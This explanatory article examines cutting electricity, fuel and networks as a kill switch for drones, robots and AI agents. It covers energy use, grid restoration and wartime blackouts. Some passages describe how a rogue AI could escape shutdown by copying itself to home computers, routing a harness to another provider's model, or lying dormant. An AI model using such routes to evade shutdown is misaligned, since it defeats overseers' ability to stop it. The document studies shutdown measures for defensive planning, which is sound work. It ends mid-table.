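# Denying electricity, batteries and networks to autonomous machines: how it would work and what limits it

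## What it means to deny power to a machine

Power denial means stopping machines by cutting off the energy they run on. People switch off the grid that supplies a machine, or keep fuel and charged batteries away from it, and wait for it to stop, without sending it commands or breaking it. The targets are autonomous machines, which choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include a small drone that picks its own route and an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to take actions on computers and usually depends on servers in a data centre. A broader form of the idea also cuts power to network-capable devices such as routers and phones, because software can run on them and some robots receive their instructions through them.

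A "kill switch" is any prepared means of stopping a system quickly, and denying it power is one physical kind. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) describes the ordinary version, which is common on factory floors and shuts a machine down after an accident. Interest in a version for AI grew in 2026, when, according to USA Today, members of the US Congress from both parties introduced bills to require one.

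The mathematician Alan Turing mentioned turning off the power to thinking machines in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk that the BBC Third Programme broadcast on 15 May 1951. Near the end he turned from the rational arguments about thinking machines to what he called the irrational ones, by which he meant people's dislike of the idea. If a machine could think, he said, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would as a species "feel greatly humbled". The text appears in *The Essential Turing* (2004), a collection of his papers edited by the philosopher Jack Copeland.

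Turing was writing about human pride and mentioned the switch only in passing, in a clause that begins with "even if". He did not claim that it would work. In 1951 it was reasonable to take the switch for granted, because a computer filled a room and ran on mains current, and whoever ran the laboratory could turn it off. Most of the difficulty since then comes from machines that are no longer confined to one room.

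### Other ways to stop a machine

Four other methods often go under the same name as power denial, and they fail in different ways.

A software stop command is the mildest form of denial. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) gives the example of Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, then blocks the credentials the agent needs for its task. The servers stay on. The method works only on agents whose requests pass through the system that checks those credentials. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, described a related weakness to USA Today. An agent consists of a language model and a "harness", a short program that calls the model and keeps the agent's memory. If one company's model stops answering,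 the harness can send the same request to another company's.

Chips could also be disabled remotely while they still have power. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed an AI chip that, as Axios explains, would not run without a valid "operating license". Manufacturers would have to build the control into the chips before any emergency, and the technology is immature. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades controls of this general type at the lowest of its three levels of readiness, which is for measures without working prototypes.

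Radio jamming drowns out the signals a machine receives but does not drain its battery. If a quadcopter gets its directions from a ground station, jamming breaks the link, and the quadcopter hovers, lands or flies home, depending on how its makers programmed it. A drone that navigates with its own camera and computer may keep flying.

Physical destruction, such as shooting down a drone, is permanent. But a gun crew has to find and hit each machine separately, so the work grows with the number of machines.

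Power denial differs from all of these methods because it acts on the supply. It works whatever software the machine runs, and one cut can stop many machines even if nobody knows where they are. However, each machine keeps running until it has used up its stored energy, and everything else on the same supply also loses power, including homes and hospitals. An undamaged machine can start again when the electricity returns, which can be an advantage or a drawback. The methods overlap when a bomb destroys a power station, because this also denies power to any robot that charges from it.

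### Three classes of machine

How much a cut achieves depends on where a machine's computing takes place and where its energy comes from. Three classes cover most cases.

Software in data centres has no battery of its own and runs on servers that draw electricity continuously from the building's supply. The strongest AI systems that people use from a phone run this way. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on AI risk, points out that turning off the phone does nothing to them. Turning off one building may not do much either, because models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, according to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026). Unlike a robot, software can also move by being copied. A copy on a home computer needs only a wall socket or a laptop battery. Such copies still belong to this class and are its hardest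 members to find.

Robots that depend on a remote link do much of their computing elsewhere. A delivery robot might send camera images to a server and receive a route in return. It therefore needs both its own battery and the electricity that runs the server and the radio masts in between. If either supply fails, the robot can no longer do useful work. Robots of this kind are probably the easiest to stop in a regional blackout, because they may have full batteries but no instructions. Designers can reduce this weakness with a fallback, such as a stored route back to base.

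Robots that carry their own energy and do their computing onboard don't need a network link. Such a drone can navigate even when every communications mast in the region is down, and it keeps going until its battery runs out. It then needs a charger, a fresh battery or its own energy source, such as a solar panel.

The boundaries can change. A drone that normally takes its route from a server may switch to an onboard computer when the link fails, so anyone planning a cut would need to know this beforehand.

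### Power, energy and endurance

The rest of the argument depends on the difference between power and energy, which mean much the same thing in everyday speech. Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts (W). Energy is the amount it uses, which can be measured in watt-hours (Wh), or power multiplied by time. A 10 W lamp that burns for five hours uses 50 Wh. A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts and a megawatt (MW) is a million, and the same prefixes apply to watt-hours. A "5 kW" label on a set of solar panels gives their maximum power output, while the energy they yield in a day depends on the hours of sun.

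Endurance is how long a machine runs on what it has stored:

endurance = usable energy ÷ average power

If a drone can safely use 80% of a 200 Wh battery, it has 160 Wh of usable energy. Drawing 400 W in flight, it can fly for 24 minutes. By the same calculation, a data centre that draws 100 MW and has enough fuel on site to generate 2,400 MWh can run for 24 hours.

A machine can extend its endurance by using less power. If the drone lands and leaves only a 2 W receiver switched on, the same 160 Wh lasts 80 hours. A drone grounded within half an hour of a power cut may therefore be able to take off again days later, provided it kept some charge in reserve.

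A machine that collects energy as it goes lasts longer still. If it uses P watts on average and collects C watts on average, its store shrinks at a rate of P minus C, and the formula becomes

endurance = usable energy ÷ (P − C)

As the power a machine collects for itself (C) approaches the power it uses (P), its endurance grows without limit. Once C equals or exceeds P, and the machine's energy storage is large enough to cover nights and bad weather, cutting the outside supply no longer stops it.

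### Local cuts and global cuts

The size of the cut matters as much as the kind of machine. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today in September 2026 that a kill switch for a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy", perhaps a matter of pulling a plug.

Vermeer is much less optimistic about denying power worldwide. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), he looked for measures that the United States could carry out alone, at short notice and across the whole world. He defines a rogue AI as a system that operates outside human control and in ways its developers or users did not intend. He excluded cutting power to data centres because he considered it too local, and in a footnote he excluded military strikes on power or computing infrastructure because they would be difficult to extend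 worldwide. These judgements are provisional, and he describes his examination as initial and cursory.

Cutting power to a single building is easy only for someone with access to the switches and the right to use them. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and legally cut power to someone else's data centre. They also point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that people can identify, but even then they consider cutting grid power a weak backstop.

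Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a similar distinction in July 2025. Most of their paper concerns slower measures, such as tracking AI chips and inspecting data centres, that governments could use to halt dangerous AI development by agreement. In an appendix on emergencies, they write that shutting down an AI system is "relatively technically straightforward" if it runs only in data centres. If it has spread across personal computers, they find it unclear whether anyone could shut it down at all. They list shutting down parts of the electrical grid as a last resort for further research, alongside cyber weapons and electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of electromagnetic energy that induces damaging voltages in wires and electronics.

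So their paper treats the grid as a research topic and gives no estimate of how large a blackout would have to be or how long it would have to last. Vermeer's two statements also don't settle whether cutting power would work across a region, which is far larger than a building and far smaller than the world. That depends on conditions that can be stated separately and checked.

### The five premises

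The case for power denial comes down to an argument with five premises.

1. Demand: the machines need energy from outside. This is false for any machine that collects as much energy as it uses, in the sense of the formula above.

2. Reach: the people imposing the cut can find the sources of that energy and cut them off. This is false if the sources are too numerous, too well hidden or in another country, or if the law forbids the cut. For software the first step is to find the hardware, and Barnett and colleagues warn that tracking down a rogue AI could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

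3. Duration: the cut outlasts stores and spares. This is false if charged batteries, fuel tanks and stocked parts last longer than anyone can keep the supply off. Ten charged batteries in a cupboard give a drone that flies five times a day another two days.

4. No replacement: nobody, and no machine, can replace the lost sources, parts and sites. This is false if trucks bring in new generators, if smugglers bring in batteries, or if software moves to a data centre outside the region. It is also false if the machines have become self-sufficient, which means able to keep going without outside supply. Self-sufficiency comes in three degrees: a machine may supply its own energy, repair itself, or manufacture its own successors. The lower degrees only buy time, because attrition (the rate at which machines and parts break or wear out) goes on reducing their number.

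5. Balance: the machines fail before the people imposing the cut are worse off than they would have been without it. This is false if water supplies and hospitals give out first, or if the blackout does more harm than the machines would have done.

Planners may be most tempted to skip the premise of balance. Vermeer sets a version of it as a condition for using EMP against a rogue AI, saying people would have to be sure that the EMP would not do more harm than the AI. He adds that if the AI kept working afterwards, for instance through shielded robots or restored backups, people would have crippled the computing, communications and electricity they needed to fight it.

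All five premises must hold together for the machines in question, which is demanding even when each premise looks likely. If each had an 80% chance of being true, and the five were independent, the chance that all were true would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. But they are not independent. Extending a blackout from two days to two weeks makes the duration premise more likely to hold and the balance premise less likely, since the people in the region also live on stored food, fuel and water. Similarly, widening a blackout makes the reach premise more likely to hold and the balance premise less likely.

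This argument is about stopping the machines altogether. A planner who only wanted to slow them down, for example by halving the number of drone flights, could cut off less power but would still have to weigh the harm to people.

### An invented region

A hypothetical region with round numbers makes the premises easier to test. It has one million people, a modern electricity grid, a fleet of drones, one large data centre, and some homes with their own solar panels and batteries.

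| What the region contains | Assumed figures | What they add up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 small drones | a 0.2 kWh battery each, five flights a day | about 1 MWh a day |
| One data centre | 100 MW, day and night | 2,400 MWh a day |
| 5,000 homes | 5 kW of solar panels each, and a battery that can run without the grid | up to 25 MW in full sun |

The drones' total assumes that each flight uses a full battery, and it ignores charging losses. The drones may have onboard computing or depend on a link to the data centre, so the fleet can represent either class of robot. The homes are an example of distributed generation, which means many small sources of electricity near their users. Each home can also run on its own panels and battery when the main grid is down, which is called islanding.

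The data centre uses as much energy in 36 seconds as the whole drone fleet uses in a day. A supply large enough for the data centre is hard to hide or replace. A small part of the output from those 5,000 roofs could keep the drones flying, and switching off the grid would not remove that source.

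## How much energy autonomous machines use

All machines need energy, but the amount matters. A machine that needs little can run for weeks on a store that nobody notices, while one that needs a lot depends on large, regular deliveries. Manufacturers publish enough figures to compare real machines, and most of the missing figures can be calculated with the endurance formula.

### From a robot's computer to an AI campus

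An autonomous robot needs power for the computer that makes its decisions. NVIDIA (2026) gives a power range of 40 to 130 W for its Jetson T5000, a module about 10 cm across that runs AI on board a robot.

A powerful onboard computer can more than double a small drone's power use. DJI fits its Matrice 4 survey drones with a 99 Wh battery and claims up to 49 minutes of flight, which implies an average power of about 121 W. Running a Jetson T5000 computer module at full power would bring the total to 251 W and cut the flight to 24 minutes, even if the module weighed nothing. DJI ran its test in still air with obstacle avoidance and AI recognition turned off, and a drone that picks its own route would probably need both features. An autonomous drone of this size therefore either carries a computer that uses much less power or flies for much less than 49 minutes.

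Legged robots use more. Spot, a four-legged robot that weighs 34 kg, has a 564 Wh battery and typically runs for about 90 minutes, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications*. That is an average of about 376 W. Powering payloads as well cuts Spot's runtime to about an hour. Figure claims in *F.03 Battery Development* that its humanoid robot runs for five hours "at peak performance" on a 2.3 kWh battery, which is an average of 460 W. The company does not define peak performance, and lifting loads continuously would presumably take more power, so five hours is probably a best case.

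The Geran-2, the Russian-built version of Iran's Shahed-136, stores far more energy because it burns petrol. This one-way attack drone has a take-off weight of 200 kg. War & Sanctions' *GERAN-2 (Shahed-136)* (2025), an entry in a Ukrainian military intelligence database, gives it a flight time of 10 to 12 hours. Other estimates vary widely. CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136*, from a Washington think tank, puts its range at 1,000 to 2,500 km, or about 6 to 14 hours in the air at 180 km/h.

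The Geran-2's fuel load is uncertain, but the drone's weight limits how much it can carry. CSIS describes a 50-horsepower engine, which is about 37 kW at full throttle. Hirth Engines, which makes two-stroke drone engines, says one of its models burns 479 g of kerosene per kilowatt-hour at its most efficient setting. At that rate, 11 hours at full throttle would take about 195 kg of fuel, almost the weight of the whole drone. Even if fuel made up half the take-off weight, the engine could deliver only about 210 kWh, an average of 19 kW over those 11 hours.

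A single AI server can draw nearly that much day and night. NVIDIA (2025) rates its DGX B300, which has eight GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), at 14.5 or 15.1 kW, depending on the power supply. A campus with 100,000 of these GPUs would need 12,500 servers, which would draw about 181 MW at the lower rating, not counting cooling.

| Machine | Power | Stored energy | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|
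| Embedded AI computer (Jetson T5000) | 40–130 W | none | depends on the robot |
| Survey drone (Matrice 4) | 121 W | 99 Wh | up to 49 minutes |
| Ground robot (Spot) | 376 W | 564 Wh | about 90 minutes |
| Humanoid robot (Figure 03) | 460 W | 2.3 kWh | 5 hours, as claimed |
| Petrol-engined drone (Geran-2) | 19 kW at most, on average | 210 kWh at most | 10–12 hours, as listed |
| Eight-GPU server (DGX B300) | 14.5 kW | none | none without a supply |
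| AI campus with 100,000 GPUs | 181 MW for the servers | none in the servers | depends on backup supplies |

For the three battery robots, the power column shows stored energy divided by endurance. The Geran-2's power and energy are the upper limits calculated above, and the campus is hypothetical.

All three battery robots use less power than a toaster. The campus uses as much as 1.5 million Matrice 4 drones in flight.

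### What the region needs each day

The thousand drones in the invented region have batteries about twice the size of the Matrice 4's and use 1 MWh a day. Chargers and batteries lose some energy as heat, so at 85% charging efficiency the fleet needs about 1.18 MWh a day from its supply, an average of 49 kW.

One diesel generator could supply this energy. A litre of diesel contains roughly 10 kWh, and a reasonably good generator turns about a third of that, 3.3 kWh, into electricity. The whole fleet would then need about 360 litres a day, which fits in two oil drums. With a poor generator that produced only 2.5 kWh per litre, it would need about 470 litres, still a small load for one van.

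Larger robots would need more energy, but not enough to change the conclusion. If the region had a thousand Figure humanoids instead of drones, each would work for five hours, recharge at the company's stated 2 kW for a little over an hour, and start again. At the same charging efficiency, they would together need about 10.6 MWh a day, or 3,200 litres of diesel.

Generators with the same yield would burn roughly 730,000 litres of fuel a day to supply the data centre's 2,400 MWh, or one 30,000-litre road tanker every hour. A 10,000-litre tank would keep the drones flying for four weeks but would run the data centre for only 20 minutes.

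However, an AI system doesn't always need a whole data centre. One DGX B300 server running continuously uses about 350 kWh a day, so three of them use roughly as much as the region's thousand drones. Its GPUs have 2.1 terabytes of memory in total, in principle more than enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) at one byte each. A generator could run it on a little over 100 litres of diesel a day, or three of the region's solar homes could run it in full sun. A power cut that ended the training of new models and stopped a service with millions of users could therefore leave one copy of a model running in a building with its own generator.

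Onboard computers use less energy still. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) lists a peak speed of 2,070 trillion low-precision operations per second within 130 W for the T5000 module. By NVIDIA's figures, the DGX B300 server is about 70 times as fast but uses over 110 times the power, so the module does more computing per watt at peak. The module has only 128 gigabytes of memory, about a sixteenth of the server's, so a robot has to run a much smaller model.

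### Why liquid fuel changes the problem

Spot's battery holds 564 Wh and weighs 5.2 kg, which is about 108 Wh per kilogram. A kilogram of petrol or kerosene contains roughly 12 kWh, more than 100 times as much, but engines lose most of it as heat. It is fairer to compare the battery with the energy that reaches the propeller. At Hirth's best fuel consumption figure of 479 g per kilowatt-hour, a kilogram of fuel delivers about 2.1 kWh, or 19 times as much as a kilogram of Spot's battery. Larger four-stroke engines use less fuel for the same energy. Uncrewed Systems Technology (2023) lists a Limbach aircraft engine that burns 255 g per kilowatt-hour, which gives 3.9 kWh per kilogram, or 36 times the battery.

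On small machines, the weight of the engine cancels fuel's weight advantage over batteries. Hirth's engine weighs 36 kg with its exhaust, more than the entire Spot robot. Not counting the weight of electric motors, a battery like Spot's is lighter than an engine and its fuel until the machine needs to store about 4 kWh. None of the battery robots in the table stores that much.

Above that size the difference becomes very large. The Shahed-107 is an Iranian drone with a 3 m wingspan. ArmyInform's *Ukrainian Intelligence reveals the structure of new Iranian Shahed-107 drones* (2025) gives its tank capacity as 28 litres, enough for about 300 km. That petrol weighs around 21 kg. If the drone's engine were as efficient as Hirth's, it would deliver about 43 kWh from a full tank, and a battery like Spot's would have to weigh 400 kg to deliver as much. The Shahed-107's engine is smaller and may well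 be less efficient, but even at half the efficiency the equivalent battery would weigh 200 kg.

*Sweet success* (Casem, 2021) reports that Vanilla, an uncrewed aircraft built for endurance, flew 12,200 miles over Edwards Air Force Base in California in 8 days and 50 minutes without refuelling. An earlier version weighed at most 600 pounds (272 kg) at take-off, according to AIN's *Small unmanned aircraft sets 56 hour flight record* (2017). It landed after 56 hours because of forecast icing and limits on the test range, with enough fuel left for another 90 hours. A blackout that began just after such an aircraft took off would have to last more than a week to affect it.

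Liquid fuel also leaves ample energy for onboard computing. A Jetson T5000 at full power would roughly double the power use of a battery-powered Matrice 4, but would add only about 1% on a drone whose engine delivers 10 to 19 kW. CSIS describes Iran sending its drones along pre-programmed paths, so they make few choices of their own, but a designer could add a computer that makes more without running short of energy.

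Ground robots can also burn fuel. BigDog, an earlier four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, ran on petrol, which gave it more horsepower but also made it noisier, according to The Robot Report. Noise is a drawback for a machine trying to avoid people, which is one reason to expect small robots to stay electric.

A blackout stops the pumps at filling stations without backup power, but this fuel stays in tanks, drums and vehicles. Suppose the region has 100,000 diesel vehicles with 20 litres left in each. Together they hold 2 million litres, enough to charge the drones for 15 years if the diesel kept that long, or to run the data centre for less than three days. Stopping the drones by cutting off their energy would require controlling the fuel as well as the grid, and the drones need so little fuel that people could carry it by hand.

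One-way drones make this harder, because a Geran-2 needs outside energy only once, before launch. Cutting off the region's fuel supply can stop the drone only if it happens before the drone is fueled.

### Machines that switch themselves off and wait

The battery robots described so far were running at full power. How long a robot can last on its battery after it stops working depends on what it leaves switched on.

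Stopping the motors may not save much energy. Boston Dynamics gives Spot a standby time of 180 minutes with the motors off, only twice its walking time. Its computers, sensors and other electronics therefore draw about 188 W on standby. To wait for days, the robot would have to turn most of these off as well.

At very low power the battery's own losses begin to count. All batteries self-discharge, which means that they slowly lose charge even when nothing is connected to them. Self-discharge can go into the endurance formula as if it were a small extra load. A machine that intends to do something useful when it wakes must also hold some energy back:

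waiting time = (usable energy − reserve) ÷ (standby power + self-discharge)

The drone in the earlier example has 160 Wh of usable energy. It keeps 80 Wh in reserve, enough for a 12-minute flight, which leaves 80 Wh for waiting. If its 200 Wh battery loses 3% of its full charge each month, which is plausible for lithium-ion cells at room temperature, it loses 6 Wh a month, or a steady 0.008 W or so. The example also assumes a timer that draws 0.01 W.

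| What the drone leaves on | Average loss | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Timer and a 2 W radio receiver | 2.02 W | about 40 hours |
| Timer, and the receiver for one minute an hour | 0.05 W | about 9 weeks |
| Timer only | 0.02 W | about 6 months |

The drone can fly for only 24 minutes, but it could wait without flying for about 11,000 times as long, or roughly six months, and a blackout meant to exhaust its battery would need to last longer than that. If it had a solar panel that collected an average of 0.02 watts, it could wait until its parts failed.

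A drone that waits with only a timer running cannot receive new orders or learn that the electricity has come back, so it must wake at a time that its operator or its own software chose in advance. A drone that listens for one minute an hour avoids most of this problem and still outlasts almost any blackout that a population could bear. While a drone waits, it does no work, which may be all that the people imposing the cut want. But they may conclude too early that the cut has worked, and restore the power or relax their defences while the drones can still fly.

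A petrol drone can sit unused for even longer, because its fuel does not drain as a battery's charge does. But petrol goes stale over months, and the drone still needs a small charged battery for its electronics.

Software in a data centre can also survive a long power cut, because the solid-state drives in its servers keep their data without electricity. But once the building's supply and any backup have failed, the software cannot restart until somebody restores the power, so a blackout stops it much more dependably than it stops a dormant drone.

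### When each machine would stop

If the region's grid failed at noon, with every battery and fuel tank full and no generators or backup supplies, software in the data centre would stop at once, and so would the work of any robot it directs. A survey drone like the Matrice 4 would land by 12:49, Spot would stop at about 1:30 pm, and the humanoid would stop at about 5 pm. A Geran-2 launched at noon could fly until around midnight, and a Vanilla aircraft until the following week. A drone that switched itself off at noon might take off again six months later.

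The heaviest user of energy stops first and is the hardest to resupply. The thousand drones would keep to their normal schedule with one generator and two drums of diesel a day, while the data centre would need a tanker every hour.

The premise of demand holds for every machine in the table, since none can work indefinitely without outside energy. But they do not all need the same supply. Switching off the grid directly affects the data centre and the robots that take their instructions from it. To stop drones that do their own computing, people would also have to keep generators, fuel and charged batteries away from them, for months if the drones can lie dormant. Switching off the grid hardly affects a petrol-engined drone, so people would have to cut off its fuel before it takes off.

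## Blacking out a regional grid

The public grid supplies the data centre and normally the drones' chargers, so switching it off seems the simplest way to cut power to both. Whether this works depends on the premises of reach and duration, meaning how much of a grid people can disable and how long they can keep it off. Figures are available from several wars.

### How a grid works and fails

Power stations generate electricity, high-voltage lines transmit it across the country, and local networks distribute it to homes and businesses at lower voltages. Transformers raise the voltage for transmission and lower it for distribution.

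Transmitting electricity at high voltage wastes less energy. For a given amount of power, raising the voltage lowers the current in proportion, and the heat lost in a wire is proportional to the square of the current. Sending 100 MW to the region's data centre at 400,000 volts instead of 20,000 cuts the current to a twentieth and the losses in the same wire to a four-hundredth. But the grid then depends on very large transformers, which manufacturers mostly build to order.

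A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match demand every second. When demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency drops below its normal 50 or 60 cycles a second. Operators keep spare capacity ready for this, and automatic switches disconnect some customers if the frequency falls too far. If that isn't enough, generators disconnect automatically to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

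The failure of one power line can cause others to fail in a similar way. Suppose three identical lines each carry 60 MW into a city, and each can safely carry 80 MW. If one line fails, the other two have to carry 90 MW each. They overload, their protective switches open, and the city loses all 180 MW although only one line has broken. Engineers call this a cascading failure. If the lines had carried only 50 MW each, the remaining two would have carried 75 MW each and the city would have kept its power.

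Connections to neighbouring grids can spread a failure, but they also let a region import power after its own stations stop. Blacking out a region therefore requires dealing with those connections as well as the local power stations.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to run the pumps, fans and control systems that start them, and they normally draw it from the grid. After a total collapse, operators carry out a "black start", beginning with the few stations that can start without the grid, often hydroelectric plants or small turbines with their own battery or diesel engine.

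The first station energises a line to a larger station, which uses the power to start its own equipment. Operators then reconnect customers in small blocks, because too large a block would lower the frequency and stop the generators again. They build up several separate islands of working grid this way. Before joining two islands, operators must match their voltages and frequencies and bring their cycles into step.

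Restarting a grid can take less than a day if the equipment is intact. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power shortly after midday on 28 April 2025, and operators had restored nearly all of it by the next morning. That collapse was an accident, and a grid company that shut down its own network on purpose could prepare the restart beforehand and might finish sooner.

An undamaged grid therefore stays off only as long as the people who control it want it to. This helps if they are the ones imposing the cut, but if an opponent controls the grid or takes it over, the cut may last only a day.

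### How long repairs take

Blackouts caused by physical damage last longer, but many last only days. Hindustan Times' *Ukraine's power grid is struggling under Russia's blitz* describes a four-day blackout in Vyshhorod, a town north of Kyiv, after a Russian attack in December 2025. The article calls that exceptionally long, even for a grid that had been under attack for months.

Power stations take longer to repair. *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (Griffith, 1994), a thesis by a US Air Force major, mentions a plant in Hanoi that was out of operation for six months after American bombing in December 1972.

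The longest waits are for large transformers. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times* reports that the average wait for a transformer rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024. In the second quarter of 2025, according to the firm's figures in Power Magazine, the wait was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks (about two years and nine months) for the units that connect power stations to the grid.

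More recent estimates vary. PwC analysts put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years, according to pv magazine (2026). Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives waits of more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest, and forecasts that a great deal of new factory capacity will open during 2026. PwC's figure is an upper limit and Rystad's are minimums, so two to four years is a reasonable range for the largest units.

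Much of the demand for transformers comes from data centres. Behr (2025), in *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*, adds that the United States expected to import 80% of its large high-voltage transformers that year. A country that lost many of them would compete with AI companies for replacements from foreign factories.

Even when a new transformer takes two years to arrive, engineers may be able to restore power sooner by installing a spare, moving a unit from a less important site, or routing power around the gap. The number of spares differs greatly from country to country. Griffith recounts that American inspectors who examined Japan's grid after the Second World War were surprised by how much spare equipment it had.

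A region that wrecked its own grid to stop a machine could wait years for full power to return, even if the machine stopped on the first day.

### Iraq and Serbia

Iraq in 1991 is the most severe recent case. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) found that the 43-day American-led bombing campaign made almost 88% of the country's generating capacity unavailable. The remaining capacity was in small plants that could probably supply only their local areas.

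Iraq had started with about 9,500 MW of generating capacity, and the highest demand its power stations had ever met was 5,160 MW. In principle, the country could have lost more than 40% of its capacity without a shortage.

The attackers had trouble telling how well the cut was working. By the second night, most cities in central and southern Iraq looked dark to pilots and on weather satellite images. But on the second day analysts in Riyadh worried that the grid might be coming back, and one of the main planners was not convinced for nearly a week that at least half of the system in those areas was down. Iraqi engineers caused some of the blackout themselves by shutting down plants to protect them. The manager of the Nasiriyah power station, for example, disconnected it on 19 January although it could still generate, so a dark city can have working power stations nearby that are ready to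 restart.

The repairs took months at least. In February 1991 an Iraqi engineer predicted that restoring full supply to Baghdad would take at least a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Baghdad May Not Have Full Power for a Year*. The Air Force survey mentions an early estimate that repairing the city's main power station would take two years, but by mid-1992 the station was reportedly running at 90% of its prewar capacity.

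The country as a whole had far less power than that in the first months. *The 1991 Gulf War* (2016), a post on the history blog Musings on Iraq, cites a Harvard estimate that generation was at 20–25% of prewar capacity four months after the fighting stopped. If the estimate refers to the full 9,500 MW, Iraq could meet about 37–46% of its prewar peak demand.

The bombing forced Iraq's leaders and armed forces onto backup power, as the planners had first wanted. The U.S. Air Force survey found no hard evidence that the bombing disrupted the leadership further or changed how Iraqis felt about their government.

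In May 1999, two months into NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, bombing cut off power to about 80% of Serbia. Earlier raids had caused only temporary outages, but the new damage could take weeks to repair, according to a newspaper report from that month reproduced on the blog space4peace (2022). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force* gives the loss as up to 80% of Serbia "at a time", so the figure is a peak.

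NATO officials said they wanted to disrupt the Yugoslav army's operations in Kosovo. It is hard to tell whether the blackout did so. Yugoslavia accepted NATO's terms in early June, but by then its oil refineries had almost stopped working and its army in Kosovo had lost 60% of its barracks, headquarters and other facilities.

### Ukraine

Russia's campaign against the Ukrainian grid has gone on for much longer. The research project Green Deal Ukraine counted 5,796 strikes by February 2026, according to UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*. At the worst point of the previous winter, conventional power stations could supply only 10.5–12 GW of an estimated peak demand of about 18 GW, leaving 33–42% of demand to be met by imports and smaller sources or go unmet.

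By January 2026 Russian strikes had damaged every power station in Ukraine, according to the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, in 24 Chasa's *Енергийният министър на Украйна*. Even undamaged generators couldn't always run at full power. Verkkouutiset's *Ydinvoimalat vähentävät tuotantoaan pommitusten takia Ukrainassa* reports that nuclear plants had to reduce their output in February because strikes had damaged the network that carries their electricity.

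The grid has kept working all the same, partly because crews repair it so quickly. A simple formula shows why this matters:

average capacity out of service = capacity lost per day × average repair time in days

If attacks put 20 MW out of action every day and repairs take 10 days on average, about 200 MW will be out at any time, however long the campaign lasts. If the attacks stop, the 200 MW comes back. Keeping a repairable grid down therefore requires continual attacks. Shmyhal counted 612 combined attacks in 2025, or about 12 a week.

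Ukraine also receives replacements from abroad. To Vima's *Ουκρανία* (2026) reports that the European Union had sent almost 10,000 generators and helped move an entire thermal power station that Lithuania donated. Attackers can't assume that destroyed equipment won't be replaced when friendly countries can send replacements on this scale.

Russia began its latest campaign in late September 2026, according to EMPR's *Russian Drones Massively Attack Energy Facilities in Several Regions, Ukrenergo Says*. In October the mayor of Kyiv said that attacks had "destroyed" the city's own generating capacity, despite repairs since the previous winter. Mediafax's *Ucraina se grăbește să-și asigure aprovizionarea cu energie înainte de venirea iernii* adds that air-raid alerts, which can last for hours, slow repair crews.

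In November the energy company DTEK reconnected nearly 8 million households in Kyiv and four regions, though some may have been counted more than once. Emergency cuts hit Kyiv again on 2 December. UA.News' *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this winter under any scenario* reports these events and a forecast by DiXi Group, a Ukrainian think tank. DiXi expects shortages in 8% of the hours between November and March if the weather is mild and there is no serious new damage, and in 68% if attacks are heavier. In the worst case, with new damage and three days at −20°C, the shortage peaks at 6.67 GW. If peak demand is still around 18 GW, that would leave Ukraine with more than 60% of the electricity it needed.

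### Caracas

The blackout in Caracas on 3 January 2026 was much shorter, and its cause remains uncertain. US forces entered the city that night and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that the lights were "largely turned off due to a certain expertise we have". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that US Cyber Command and Space Command had helped prepare the way by "layering different effects".

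US officials have confirmed on the record that American forces turned off the lights and that Cyber Command took part in the operation. But in those remarks, neither Trump nor Caine said a cyberattack caused the blackout. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, says Cyber Command may have provided reconnaissance, disruption or both.

Unnamed officials went further and told *The New York Times* that cyberattacks had cut the power and disrupted air-defence radars, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. But Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* cites photographs and videos of significant physical damage at at least three substations. Trump has since suggested that a "discombobulator" caused the blackout, CyberScoop reports.

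Most residents lost power for only a few minutes, but some neighbourhoods near the base where US forces seized Maduro waited three days for it to return, according to Ars Technica's *Why I'm withholding certainty that "precise" US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity* (2026), which relays the *Times* account. A cyberattack may have caused the brief, widespread outage and physical damage the longer one near the base, but this is a guess.

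The raid succeeded, though nobody outside the US military can say how much the blackout contributed. A few minutes without electricity would not drain the battery of a Matrice 4 in flight, but could interrupt a robot that depends on a remote link. IT-Online reports that NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, recorded a loss of connectivity in parts of Caracas that matched the power cuts.

| Blackout | Largest loss of supply | Time to restoration | Effect on military operations |
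|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | about 88% of generating capacity | 20–25% of capacity running after four months; Baghdad's main plant at 90% by mid-1992 | forces switched to backup power; no hard evidence of wider effects |
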